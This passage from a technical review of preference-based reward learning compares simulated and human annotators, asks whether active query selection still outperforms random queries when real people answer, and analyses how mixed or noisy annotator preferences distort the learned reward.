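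Early and colleagues add that people consider what they expect to happen later, and that their response to one moment can depend on what came before it. A judge scoring a gymnastics routine, for example, must remember which moves the gymnast has completed. Their experiments used simulated annotators, so the results show that a learner can recover such dependencies, but not how common these dependencies are in people's answers.

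The robotics results from Yuan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They trained two kinds of reward model on the crowd's labels and, separately, on the scripted ones. A simple network scored each time step on its own and added up the scores, while a transformer could use the earlier part of the clip and give some moments more weight. Each kind of model was tested on three groups of tasks with three training algorithms, which allows nine comparisons of average scores. The crowd's labels led to a higher average score than the scripted ones in only one of the nine comparisons with the simple network, but in six with the transformer.

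One would expect this if people do not add up separate rewards, because only the transformer could then represent how they judge. But each result comes from three runs and some of the gaps are small, so the pattern could partly be chance.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The regret model assumes the annotator expects perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people instead judge actions by what they believe the agent is capable of. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an annotator who expects the car to swerve will prefer the longer one.

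In a simpler version, the safe action earns 0, while the risky action leads to a second decision worth either +10 or −10. An annotator who expects the agent to decide correctly will prefer the risky action. If the trained agent gets the second decision wrong 60% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average, so the annotator has taught the agent the wrong choice.

Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the perfect agent in the regret model with the agent that the annotator imagines. They also prove that if the annotator's estimate of an action's long-term value is off by at most δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. The bound is loose, since with γ = 0.99 an error of 1 allows a loss of up to 100. It also assumes noiseless preferences between single steps.

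To see what happens in practice, they simulated annotators in a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent took random actions some of the time, and the annotator assumed a rate of random actions that could be right or wrong. The table gives the average return after training:

| Rate the annotator assumed | Real rate 0% | Real rate 10% | Real rate 30% | Real rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
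| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. Wrongly assuming a perfect agent made the result at most about 1.1 worse than under the best belief, whereas underestimating a perfect agent made it at least 4.4 worse. In this grid, at least, the regret model's optimistic assumption was fairly safe.

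Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect real people's answers. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another saw it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the final analysis used 46 from each group. It included only answers given with very high confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Excluding ties, a random person from the crash group would lean more towards caution than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

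A standard simulated annotator can't show this effect, because its answers depend only on the rewards in the two clips. The effect could matter for active learning in particular, because active and random learners show people different clips. If one video of a crash can change people's later answers, a series of queries might too. An active learner that keeps showing annotators strange or clumsy behaviour could make them more cautious. Dandekar and colleagues did not vary how the queries were chosen, so this remains a guess.

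### The case that simulation is good enough

Despite these differences, there is a good case for simulated annotators. Metcalf and colleagues say that their results "justify the use of synthetic labellers to develop and ablate" preference-learning methods (ablating a method means removing parts of it to see what each contributes). They expect conclusions from simulation to hold for people at least until the final round of feedback. In their data, the scores up to that point never differed by more than 0.02.

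Yuan and colleagues found similarly small differences with the most reliable of their three training algorithms. Its average scores with crowd and scripted labels differed by at most about 4 points in every group of robotics tasks, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Where the gaps were larger, as in Breakout or the left turn, people's labels often gave the better result, so testing with simulated labels does not always make a method look better than it would with people's labels.

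Researchers also mostly use simulation to find out which of two methods is better, which doesn't require an annotator that is realistic in every detail. The method by Kharyal and colleagues beat an earlier rating-based method with simulated ratings and again with people's (p < 0.006). The method in *Residual Reward Models* outperformed PEBBLE with both kinds of annotator, as RIME did in the backflip test. In all three comparisons, the method that did better with simulated annotators also did better with people, though the studies are small and researchers may be less likely to publish a test in which their method fails with people.

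Such rankings might hold when both methods learn from the same kind of queries. An unrealistic annotator then tends to help or harm both, so much of the error cancels out in the comparison.

That reason is weakest for the active gain, because active and random learners put different queries to the annotator. Suppose people agreed with the oracle on 85% of random pairs but only 71% of the pairs that disagreement sampling selects. If people did the labeling, 29% of the active learner's labels would conflict with the oracle's, compared with 15% of the random learner's, and a test with the oracle would not show this disadvantage. If people agreed with the oracle equally often on both kinds of pair, the simulated comparison would be much fairer. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs from disagreement sampling, so their data cannot show which case holds.

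## Active against random selection on human answers

Agreement rates give only indirect evidence of how much of the active gain remains with real annotators. A direct test gives an active learner and a random learner the same number of human answers and compares the rewards they learn. Zhou and Biyik ran such a test on recorded crowd labels and found no gain over random selection for any of their five methods. The live user studies described later instead compare one active method with another.

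### Scoring without a known reward

Alignment, the score that Bıyık and colleagues took from a 2017 paper by Sadigh and colleagues, can be computed only when the true reward weights are known. They are known in simulation, but the household robot's owner cannot say how many points a metre of distance from the vase is worth, so experiments with people need a different score.

Some researchers tell participants which preferences to teach. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, told 25 people to prefer robot-arm movements that avoid passing over electronics, and delivery routes that avoid asphalt. They then measured how well each learned reward correlated with a reward function they had written to match these instructions.

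This kind of score measures how well the learner infers an instruction people are following, which may be easier than finding out what they want. Instructions also leave out the exact trade-offs. The reward function for delivery routes subtracts 1 point per unit of distance, plus another 5 on asphalt or 0.1 on a paved path. A paved detour therefore scores better than an asphalt road even if it is five times as long (a loss of 5.5 points against 6). Nobody told the participants this, so someone who avoided asphalt only when the detour was reasonably short would have lowered the learner's score with sensible answers.

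A learner can also achieve a high correlation after learning only part of the reward. The tabletop reward gives electronics a weight of −2, path length −1, and two other groups of objects −0.1 each. If all four features varied equally and independently, a learner that knew only to avoid electronics would reach a correlation of 0.89.

Another approach is to set aside some of the answers and test how well the learned reward predicts them. People can then answer by their own preferences. Zhou and Biyik score predictions by average log-likelihood, the average natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigned to each person's actual answer. A perfect learner scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores −0.69.

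Log-likelihood penalises overconfidence, sometimes severely. A learner that always gives 90% probability to the option it ranks first, and is right 70% of the time, scores −0.76, which is worse than giving each option 50%. Its accuracy would be 70%, which doesn't reveal the overconfidence. Both measures also reward a learner for reproducing a person's bad habits, such as picking whichever path appears on the left.

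Experimenters can also show people the behaviour that results from the learned reward. Bıyık and colleagues computed the best trajectory under each of two learned rewards and asked participants which one suited them better. This test comes closest to measuring what a robot's owner cares about, but it reduces a session to a single rating and cannot separate two methods whose rewards lead to the same path. It also requires a search for the best trajectory. Bıyık and colleagues skipped the test on a real robot because its many possible actions made the search require too much computation.

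Many researchers also ask how easy the queries were. Ease matters to the people answering, but it is weak evidence of learning. In the crowd study by Metcalf and colleagues, the pairs with the highest agreement were not the most informative for the learner.

### Live sessions and recorded answers

In a live session, the learner presents each query to a person as soon as it is chosen. Every method needs its own answers from each participant, so query budgets are small. The three live studies below used 6 to 15 queries per method and task.

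Alternatively, experimenters can replay human answers collected in advance. People label a pool of pairs, and the experimenters reveal an answer only when the learner selects that pair. They can then run active and random selection on the same labels as many times as they like, without a person getting practised or tired between methods.

In a replay, the learner can ask only about pairs that people have already labelled, and the recorded answer to a pair is the same whatever the learner showed before it. If a series of clumsy clips makes people more cautious, as the crash video did in the experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, a replay will not show that effect. Repeated runs also reuse the same people's answers, so they show how much the results vary with the choice of pairs but not with the choice of people.

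Nadagouda and colleagues answered the learner's queries with recorded labels from one randomly chosen person who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The learner represented each summary by 128 numbers and tried to predict which of two the person would prefer. Using one person avoids mixing different tastes but gives only weak support for general conclusions. They report that the learner predicted about as well with a fast way of choosing queries as with a search through the whole pool. They do not discuss how either method compares with random queries on these labels.

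### The simulated half of Zhou and Biyik's experiment

The study by Zhou and Biyik is valuable because it tested the same ten learners on both simulated and human labels. The learners were five methods, each run with active and with random queries. The 12 tasks covered walking and running, navigating mazes, and twirling a pen with a robot hand. The simulated version had a budget of 60 queries about 50-step clips.

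The five methods all use a neural network as the reward function but represent uncertainty about it differently. Besides the ensemble and dropout, they include the Laplace method, which fits a bell curve around the trained network's parameters, and last-layer MCMC, which samples many possible versions of the network's final layer. PreferenceEKF, the paper's own method, fits a bell curve over 200 combinations of parameters and updates it after each answer with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements.

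With simulated labels and queries chosen by information gain, three of the five methods clearly gained from active selection:

| Method | Active gain (normalised area under the curve) | Gain relative to the spread between seeds (Cohen's d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | +0.12 | 4.93 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace | +0.04 | 0.90 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | +0.03 | 1.92 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.59 | 0.077 |
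| Dropout | −0.02 | −0.36 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained a lot from active queries partly because it did so badly with random ones. Switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF helped more than switching to active queries, since the ensemble with active queries still scored about 0.04 less than PreferenceEKF with random ones.

The gains also depended on the acquisition function. When Zhou and Biyik switched to disagreement sampling or predictive entropy, neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer MCMC did better than with random queries, even though the labels were still simulated. On two tasks, PreferenceEKF did far worse with disagreement sampling than with random queries.

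It is not entirely clear how noisy the simulated labels were. Zhou and Biyik write in the main text that they drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model. In the appendix, they give β = 7 with 5–15% mistakes, and elsewhere 5–10% flipped labels. But when they introduce the crowd experiment, they say the simulated annotator always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, which would mean its labels had no noise.

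The descriptions that include mistakes are probably right, since they roughly agree with each other and Zhou and Biyik chose a noise setting for PreferenceEKF to allow for such errors. If so, the comparison that follows is between people and a nearly matched simulated annotator. If the labels were instead noiseless, the simulated annotator never makes mistakes, and some loss of performance with people would be unsurprising.

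### The same learners on crowd labels

To test on human answers, Zhou and Biyik used the crowd labels that Yuan and colleagues had collected for *Uni-RLHF*. They reran all ten learners on 12 tasks, with 5 random seeds instead of 12. No learner predicted the held-out answers well, and none of the five methods did better with active queries than with random ones.

These results appear only as a plot, without a table or significance tests, so one of the methods could retain a small gain or have a small loss.

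Two other experiments in the same paper help narrow down the cause. In one, the learners worked from images instead of exact positions and speeds, and the labels were again simulated. Active PreferenceEKF showed what Zhou and Biyik call a "promising improvement" over random queries across three tasks, although the result varied by task. Harder input alone therefore does not seem to remove the gain. The other experiment used recordings of real robot arms, but no person compared the clips. Instead, Zhou and Biyik paired each successful attempt with a failed one and labelled the successful attempt as preferred.

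### Why the gain may have disappeared

Zhou and Biyik, who designed PreferenceEKF mainly for a single annotator, suspect that the crowd's labels reflect several different preferences. All five methods fit one reward function. If some people care about speed and others about a steady gait, no single function can predict both groups' answers, and the answer to a well-chosen query may depend mostly on who answers it.

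This is plausible, but Zhou and Biyik did not test it. They could have done so by, for example, training on one worker's labels at a time. There is also some reason to doubt it, because the instructions and quality filter that Yuan and colleagues used should have made standards similar across workers.

Ordinary mistakes could produce much the same result. If every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the best possible score, even for a learner that knows the true probabilities, is −0.33, which is 0.37 better than a coin toss. If the chance is 30%, the best possible score is −0.61, which is 0.08 better. Active selection would then have less than a quarter as much room to improve on random selection as it has at the 10% error rate.

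More mistakes than expected would also have made PreferenceEKF's noise setting too low. Zhou and Biyik chose a setting that allowed for roughly 7% label errors and found that performance was sensitive to this choice. When they set the noise too low relative to the learner's initial uncertainty, its predictions improved for a few queries and then steadily got worse. A crowd with a higher error rate could have had the same effect on both the active and the random version, and it would also have distorted the active version's choice of queries.

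A smaller pool of pairs seems a less likely cause. The simulated learners could choose from 150,000 pairs per task, but Zhou and Biyik do not state how many crowd-labelled pairs were available. Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons for each of their Atari games. If the pools for the control tasks were about as large, 60 queries would have used only 3% of each pool. The best of 2,000 randomly drawn pairs would typically rank in the top 0.05% of a much larger pool. With the smaller pool, active selection would lose some of its advantage, but probably not all of it.

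The smaller number of seeds could hide only some of the gains. If each gain were as large as in simulation and the spread between seeds stayed the same, the effect sizes in the table above imply that, with five seeds, the gain would be 7.8 standard errors above zero for the ensemble, 3.0 for last-layer MCMC, 1.4 for Laplace and 0.9 for PreferenceEKF. The absence of a visible gain is therefore informative for the ensemble and last-layer MCMC, but it is weak evidence about PreferenceEKF, which hardly gained anything in simulation either.

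The poor fit of all the learners is harder to dismiss. A learner that has learned almost nothing has little basis for judging which query would help. Dropout is a possible example from simulation. It gained nothing from active queries in the main experiment, and in a separate test with different numbers of sampled models, its final log-likelihood ranged from −0.61 to −0.82, about as good as a coin toss or worse. But a mediocre fit does not always prevent a gain. An ensemble of five networks scored only −0.52 in that separate test, yet had the largest active gain of all the methods in the main experiment.

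Mixed preferences, frequent mistakes or a wrong model of how people judge clips could each produce a poor fit. The previous section gave reasons to expect a wrong model, since people do not seem to add up rewards over a clip as the learners assume.

The published comparison changes the labels and the number of seeds together, and possibly the pool. One further experiment would separate most of these explanations. The benchmark tasks have known rewards, so the simulated annotator could label the same pairs that the crowd labelled, and the learners could run on both sets of labels with the same five seeds. If the gain returned with simulated labels, neither the pool nor the number of seeds could explain its loss. Researchers could then add random errors to the simulated labels until the learners fitted them as badly as the crowd's, which would show how much of the loss comes from random noise.

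### Information gain against volume removal

In the user study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people answered live queries in the simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 did so with a real Fetch robot. Before the session, participants ranked the features, described in plain language, to help them answer consistently. Each person then answered 30 queries, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal. The queries came in random order and participants did not know which method had chosen each one, so tiredness and practice should have affected both methods about equally.

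After each query, participants rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the options apart. They rated the queries chosen by information gain as easier than those chosen by volume removal in all three environments (p < 0.005). They were also more often unable to tell the options apart with volume removal, and this difference was significant for driving and tossing.

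At the end of those two tasks, participants compared the best trajectories under the two learned rewards. They preferred the trajectory from the reward learned through information gain (p < 0.05 for both tasks). The study therefore supports the matched simulations' finding that information gain is the better of these two acquisition functions.

The user study does not show that information gain or volume removal is better than random selection, because no participant answered random queries. Participants found information gain's queries easier than volume removal's, but they might not have found them much easier than random ones. In the simulations, simulated people made only slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random queries. If that is also true of real people, random queries would have felt almost as easy, and most of the measured difference would come from volume removal's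 tendency to choose near-ties.

The later journal article by Bıyık and colleagues describes two more user studies on a Fetch arm. The baselines it lists are methods that use only one source of data, active methods that ignore how hard a query is for a person, and methods that collect demonstrations and comparisons in a different order. It does not list random querying as a baseline.

### Better candidates in CRED

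Tung and colleagues argue that active learners often have poor queries to choose from. In many earlier methods, the robot generates paths by acting at random and then picks the most informative pair. Their method, CRED, instead samples several reward functions that are still plausible, keeps those that differ most, and finds the best path under each. It then picks the pair with the highest information gain. It also changes the environment, for example by replacing grass with gravel, and searches for the version in which the best pair would be most informative.

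In the user study, 25 people aged 20 to 39 answered six queries per task. Each person tried CRED and two other methods in random order. One generated random paths in randomly altered environments. The other followed the robot's current best guess of the reward, with some random exploration. The table gives the median correlation between the learned reward and the one participants were asked to teach.

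| Task | CRED | Random paths and environments | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cup over a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery route | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Participants also rated CRED's queries as easier (a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for random paths and 5 for the best guess) and reported a lower mental workload. All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the gap between 0.97 and 0.75. Tung and colleagues mention a few outliers in that task who may not have followed the instructions.

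The baseline with random paths is an active method, though it is easy to mistake for random selection. Its candidates are random, but it picks the pair with the highest information gain from among them, just as CRED does. The study therefore measures the value of better candidates and environments, but not how much either method gains by choosing among its candidates.

The simulated test on delivery routes was misleading in another way. With simulated users, the baseline with random paths did about as well as CRED, but with people it did clearly worse. Tung and colleagues explain that the baseline's paths did not have to reach the goal, which made them more varied and so more informative to a simulated annotator, which can calculate the reward of any path, however strange. People found such paths hard to interpret. In three comparisons described in the previous section, the method that did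 better with simulated annotators also did better with people, but here a clear difference between the methods appeared only with people.

### A better starting point in *Asking Smarter Questions*

*Asking Smarter Questions* reports larger effects from a smaller study, in which twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. They knew the four objectives: keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. The robot had already seen flawed demonstrations in which a simulated teacher ignored either the laptop or the person.

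The study compared two sets of starting beliefs for the robot. The uninformed robot learned from the demonstrations as given, while the informed one discarded what they implied about the ignored feature. In half the conditions, the robot also explained which feature it was unsure about and asked people to focus on it. Each participant completed all four combinations in a balanced order, answering ten queries on each of two tasks per combination, 80 in total. Both robots chose their queries by information gain.

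After ten queries, the researchers used the taught reward to score the robot's top-ranked movements. Starting beliefs (F(1, 11) = 126.68, p < 0.001) and explanations (F(1, 11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) both had very large effects. Compared with the uninformed robot without explanations, scores improved by 1.36 standard deviations with better starting beliefs alone, 1.55 with explanations alone and 5.84 with both.

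These are best-case figures, because every condition used correct information about which feature the teacher had ignored. In ordinary use, the robot would have to infer this from the demonstrations and would sometimes be wrong. The study also did not compare active with random selection on human answers, since all four conditions used active selection.

The simulated experiments included a random version, as did a test in which a real arm carried a knife through a kitchen. People did not answer queries for the kitchen test, and the arm only performed movements chosen beforehand. When the demonstrations had ignored the cat or the stove, random queries led to movements that passed too close to it. Standard information gain without the corrected beliefs led to the same kind of mistake. The robot's starting beliefs visibly affected its movements, but active selection alone apparently did not.

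Explanations again had different effects with simulated and human annotators. Adding them to the standard method made it level off at a lower reward in simulation, but helped with people. This is probably because the simulated annotator, when given no explanation, already weighs every feature as the true reward requires, so an instruction to focus on one feature can only remove information. Real people may overlook the feature unless somebody points it out. They also found the queries easier to answer with an explanation and reported less workload, although some disliked having to concentrate on a single feature.

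### Earlier comparisons with random queries

The belief that active queries save human effort is older than these studies. In their journal article, Bıyık and colleagues credit several earlier robotics papers, including the one by Sadigh and colleagues from 2017, with "significant gains" in the number of comparisons needed. They also criticise those papers for not taking the person into account and for using acquisition functions that produce very difficult questions. A simulated annotator is not burdened by difficult questions, so the difference between gains in simulation and gains with people could be largest for these methods.

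In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also from 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, in one case replacing disagreement sampling with random selection. Disagreement sampling made the results worse on some tasks. This test used synthetic answers based on the tasks' true rewards, although other experiments in the paper used human answers.

### What a live test would need

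A random-selection arm would not have added much work to the live studies. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, ten random queries for each of the two tasks would have raised the total per person from 80 to 100. In the study by Bıyık and colleagues, another 15 queries would have raised the total from 30 to 45. Tung and colleagues, however, had to limit their study to three methods to avoid tiring participants.

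Studies of this size could also detect a fairly large gain from active selection, but they could easily miss a smaller one. If each person tries both versions, 12 participants give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, and 25 give the same chance for 0.6. The better beliefs and the explanations in *Asking Smarter Questions* both had effects well above that.

The random and active queries would have to come from the same candidates. Otherwise, the effect of choosing queries actively could not be separated from the effect of candidate quality, as in the CRED study. Presenting both kinds of query in random order, as Bıyık and colleagues did with their two active methods, would balance the effects of practice and fatigue across them. Repeating the test on simulated annotators, with the same candidates and number of queries, would then show how much of the simulated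 gain remains when people answer.

The table compares the studies on these points. "Matched simulation" here includes simulations that come close to a full match.

| Study | Real people | Random arm on their answers | Matched simulation alongside | Active gain with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Biyik | Yes, recorded crowd labels | Yes | Yes, with more seeds | None found |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | Yes, 15 and 12 live participants | No | Yes | Not measured |
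| Tung and colleagues | Yes, 25 live participants | No, only the candidates were random | Simulated users, with no noise level given | Not measured |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | Yes, 12 live participants | No, only in simulation | Yes | Not measured |
| Nadagouda and colleagues | Yes, one person's recorded labels | No result discussed | Separate tests on synthetic data | Not reported |
| Christiano and colleagues, test of query selection | No | Random arm on synthetic answers only | No, the answers were noiseless | Not measured |

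## When many annotators are treated as one

Zhou and Biyik suspect that their crowd holds several different preferences. We can use the Bradley-Terry formula to work out how such a mix would affect a learner.

Most learners treat everyone's answers as coming from one person. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that three influential papers on training language models did this, even though those papers reported that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

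### A reward difference that nobody holds

Suppose the household robot collects answers from many owners, 70% of them cautious and 30% hurried. In query A, the wide path is worth 2 more than the quick one to a cautious owner and 2 less to a hurried one. At β = 1, the share of owners who pick the wide path is

0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652

A learner that fits a single reward function estimates the reward difference at which one Boltzmann-rational person would pick the wide path 65.2% of the time, which is ln(0.652 / 0.348), or 0.63. No owner puts the difference at 0.63, and the average of their values is 0.8.

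For one pair this does little harm, because some reward difference always fits. The trouble starts when pairs are connected. Add an even wider path, worth another 2 to a cautious owner and another −2 to a hurried one:

| Comparison | Cautious owners | Hurried owners | Share picking the wider path | Prediction from one reward function fitted to the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and quick | +2 | −2 | 65% | 65% |
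| Widest and wide | +2 | −2 | 65% | 65% |
| Widest and quick | +4 | −4 | 69% | 78% |

In a Bradley-Terry model the differences add up, so the learner predicts a difference of 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26 in the last row, which gives 78%. The real share can never pass 70%, because only 70% of owners are cautious. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot, in general, represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

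If the learner instead knew how far apart the paths were for a cautious owner and fitted β, it would estimate β as 0.31 from the first two rows and 0.20 from the last. The crowd seems to get less reliable as the options move apart, even though each owner gets more reliable. Random changes in a person's weights from query to query have a similar effect. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, information gain did only about as well as random selection under this kind of noise, and the same could happen when annotators have mixed preferences.

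### The mix of queries changes the result

When all annotators share a reward function and the learner's model is correct, the choice of queries affects only how quickly the learner finds that function. When annotators have different reward functions, the choice of queries also affects which function the learner ends up with.

According to Shirali and colleagues, a learner that fits a single reward to unlimited answers from many people ranks options by their *Borda count*, the probability that a random person prefers the option to a random alternative. The ranking therefore depends on how often each alternative appears in the queries. In one of their examples, half the people value options A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4, so the average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4. If C makes up 2% of the alternatives and A and B share the rest equally, B ranks highest.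 If C makes up 4%, A ranks highest, even though B has the highest average reward.

To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions. A different mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the mix was enough. They calculated the comparisons from a choice model because the surveys did not ask people to compare options in pairs.

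An active learner changes this mix by design. It could therefore reach a different ranking from a random learner querying the same crowd, no matter how many answers both collect. Whether active learning appears to help or hurt would then depend on which ranking the experimenters treat as correct. Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward but call the choice a social and policy question.

### Disagreement mistaken for ignorance

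Suppose thousands of answers to query A have shown that 65% of owners pick the wide path. More answers would teach the learner nothing about how the crowd answers that query, but predictive entropy still scores it at 0.93 bits out of a possible 1. Query D, where every owner agrees that one path is better by 2, starts at 1 bit, drops below A once the learner gives the better path a probability above 65%, and ends at 0.53. So entropy sampling stops choosing D too early and keeps choosing A. It measures only how unpredictable an answer is, and therefore can't distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty about the reward.

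Zhao and Jun's method, which assumes one true reward function for everyone, would have a similar problem. It concentrates on pairs whose confidence interval for the reward difference still includes zero. If owners were split 51 to 49 between cautious and hurried, the apparent difference in query A would be 0.03, even though every owner has a clear preference. The learner would treat the query as a near-tie and could use much of its budget on it.

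Information gain subtracts the noise predicted in the annotator's answers, so a query's score depends on what the model can treat as noise. If the reward difference in query A can take any value, the learner's estimate settles on 0.63, it predicts 65% with confidence, and the query scores near zero. The learner then stops selecting the query, even though the reward it has learned matches no annotator's. Disagreement sampling also stops selecting the query once all its reward models predict 65%.

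A more rigid model does worse. Suppose the model allows only two possibilities, that everyone is cautious or that everyone is hurried, but the owners are split evenly between the two. After four answers on average, the learner assigns 98% probability to one possibility, and which one is a matter of chance. Whenever later answers cancel that lead, the query's score returns to 0.47 bits, making it worth asking again.

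Information gain handles the disagreement properly only if the model gives each person a hidden type. Once such a model has learned both groups' rewards and the 70/30 split, another answer to query A provides no information about either reward, but it provides 0.40 bits about whether this particular owner is cautious. A learner should therefore ask the query if it controls a robot that works for this owner, but not if it is learning one reward function for everybody and will never interact with this owner again.

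Mixed preferences also limit how well any learner can score. On query A, the best possible average log-likelihood is −0.37 for a learner that is given the type of owner answering and −0.65 for one that isn't. A coin toss scores −0.69, so a mixed crowd could explain the poor fit that Zhou and Biyik found.

### Values, effort and missing preferences

Very different crowds can produce the same 65%. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average answer to a query. Such choices don't reveal lasting disagreement, which is how much people's own average answers vary (with answers coded as +1 and −1), or how often people have no strict preference. An even split could come from a crowd that answers at random, from two opposed camps, or from people who are all indifferent.

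Asking the same person twice reveals the lasting disagreement:

P(two people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = ½ × lasting disagreement

In the 70/30 crowd, two randomly chosen owners disagree on query A 45% of the time, while a single owner asked twice gives different answers 21% of the time. If all owners had the same reward difference of 0.63, both figures would be 45%. To find out how many people have no strict preference, the experimenters have to include that as a possible answer.

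The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their preferences. But people who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes careless answers look like firm preferences. Guaranteeing the right remedy for one query with 95% confidence also takes about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers, using the values from the simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, although their simulated learner did well with at most 64. Their tests used only synthetic data.

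*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds the case of an annotator with no real preference, whose answer may depend on the wording or on the order of the options. An annotator who picks the left path out of habit would pass the repeat test unless the experimenters swapped the sides.

Each cause needs its own remedy:

| Why answers differ | What happens when people answer again | Remedy |
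|---|---|---|
| People value different things | Each person mostly repeats their answer | Learn a reward function for each person or group, then decide how to combine them |
| Some people are careless or lack expertise | They often change their answer | Estimate each person's reliability, give weak answers less weight, or ask someone better |
| People have no clear preference | Answers change, or follow the wording and order | Offer "about equal", or drop the query |

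Treating a difference in values as carelessness can lead a learner to ignore some people's preferences. A learner that fits one reward function and a separate β for each person would find that hurried owners, who make up 30% of all owners, pick the "better" path only 12% of the time. No positive β fits a rate below 50%, so the learner would set theirs to zero and ignore their choices. Freedman and colleagues also warn that biased reliability estimates could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background and so exclude some people's views.

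Low effort can itself take different forms. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe one annotator who answers properly part of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, and another who always looks at the options but has a lower β. The table compares them at half effort:

| Reward difference | Right answers at full effort (β = 1) | Coin toss half the time | β = 0.5 |
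|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 75% | 95% |

An active learner can partly make up for a low β by asking easier questions, but the coin-tosser answers even the easiest questions correctly at most 75% of the time.

To monitor effort, Liu and colleagues recommend including *golden questions*, whose right answers are nearly certain, and paying a bonus to annotators who do well on them. Because annotators adjust their effort to the test, adding golden questions improves monitoring much more slowly than it would in an ordinary statistical test. In an experiment with people recruited through Prolific, golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention checks. Golden questions should also look like the other questions, which may be difficult with entropy sampling because it favours close calls, among which an obvious question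 stands out.

### What pairwise answers cannot reveal

If people differ in what they value, the learner has to work out which groups exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) credits Qin and colleagues with showing that hidden types of annotator cannot be identified from pairwise comparisons, only from rankings of three or more options. The paper it cites, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), and its result is narrower than that claim.

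Chidambaram and colleagues assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights vary between people, and that each person answers one query. Suppose half the people have certain weights and the other half have the exact opposite. The answers to every query then split 50:50, whatever the weights are, so even infinitely many answers can't reveal them.

Asking people to choose the best of three options can distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. Say three paths are worth 2, 0 and −2 to half the people, and −2, 0 and 2 to the rest. Every pairwise comparison still splits evenly, but when people choose among all three, only 12% pick the path worth 0, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

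The general result comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues and has several conditions. The distribution of weights must not have very heavy tails (normal, uniform and exponential distributions qualify). The options' features must vary freely in every direction around zero, and the options a person sees must be independent of that person's weights. Under these conditions, people need only name their favourite, not rank all three. An active learner that adapts its queries to a person's earlier answers breaks the independence condition, but one that asks each person a single question does not necessarily break it.

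Three-way answers are not always necessary. Chidambaram and colleagues show that varied pairwise answers from the same person also work, if there are at least as many of them as the reward function has parameters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that even anonymous pairwise answers are almost always enough if there are exactly two types of people and at least five items. This is plausible because five items form ten pairs, which give ten observed shares to determine nine unknowns (two sets of rewards and the groups' proportions). Four items give only six shares for seven unknowns. One of the rare exceptions is two groups of equal size with exactly opposite preferences, and nearly opposite groups of similar size would presumably take a great many answers to separate.

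Chidambaram and colleagues tested their result on simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Their algorithm alternates between guessing each person's type and training a language model for each type. With one answer per person, it predicted the preferences of the two opposite types with 52% and 55% accuracy when trained on two-way choices, and 58% for both when trained on three-way choices. Accuracy for the third type fell from 65% to 63%. A version trained on much more data with the true types reached 71% to 77%. Part of the improvement for the opposite types may simply come from the extra information in a three-way choice.

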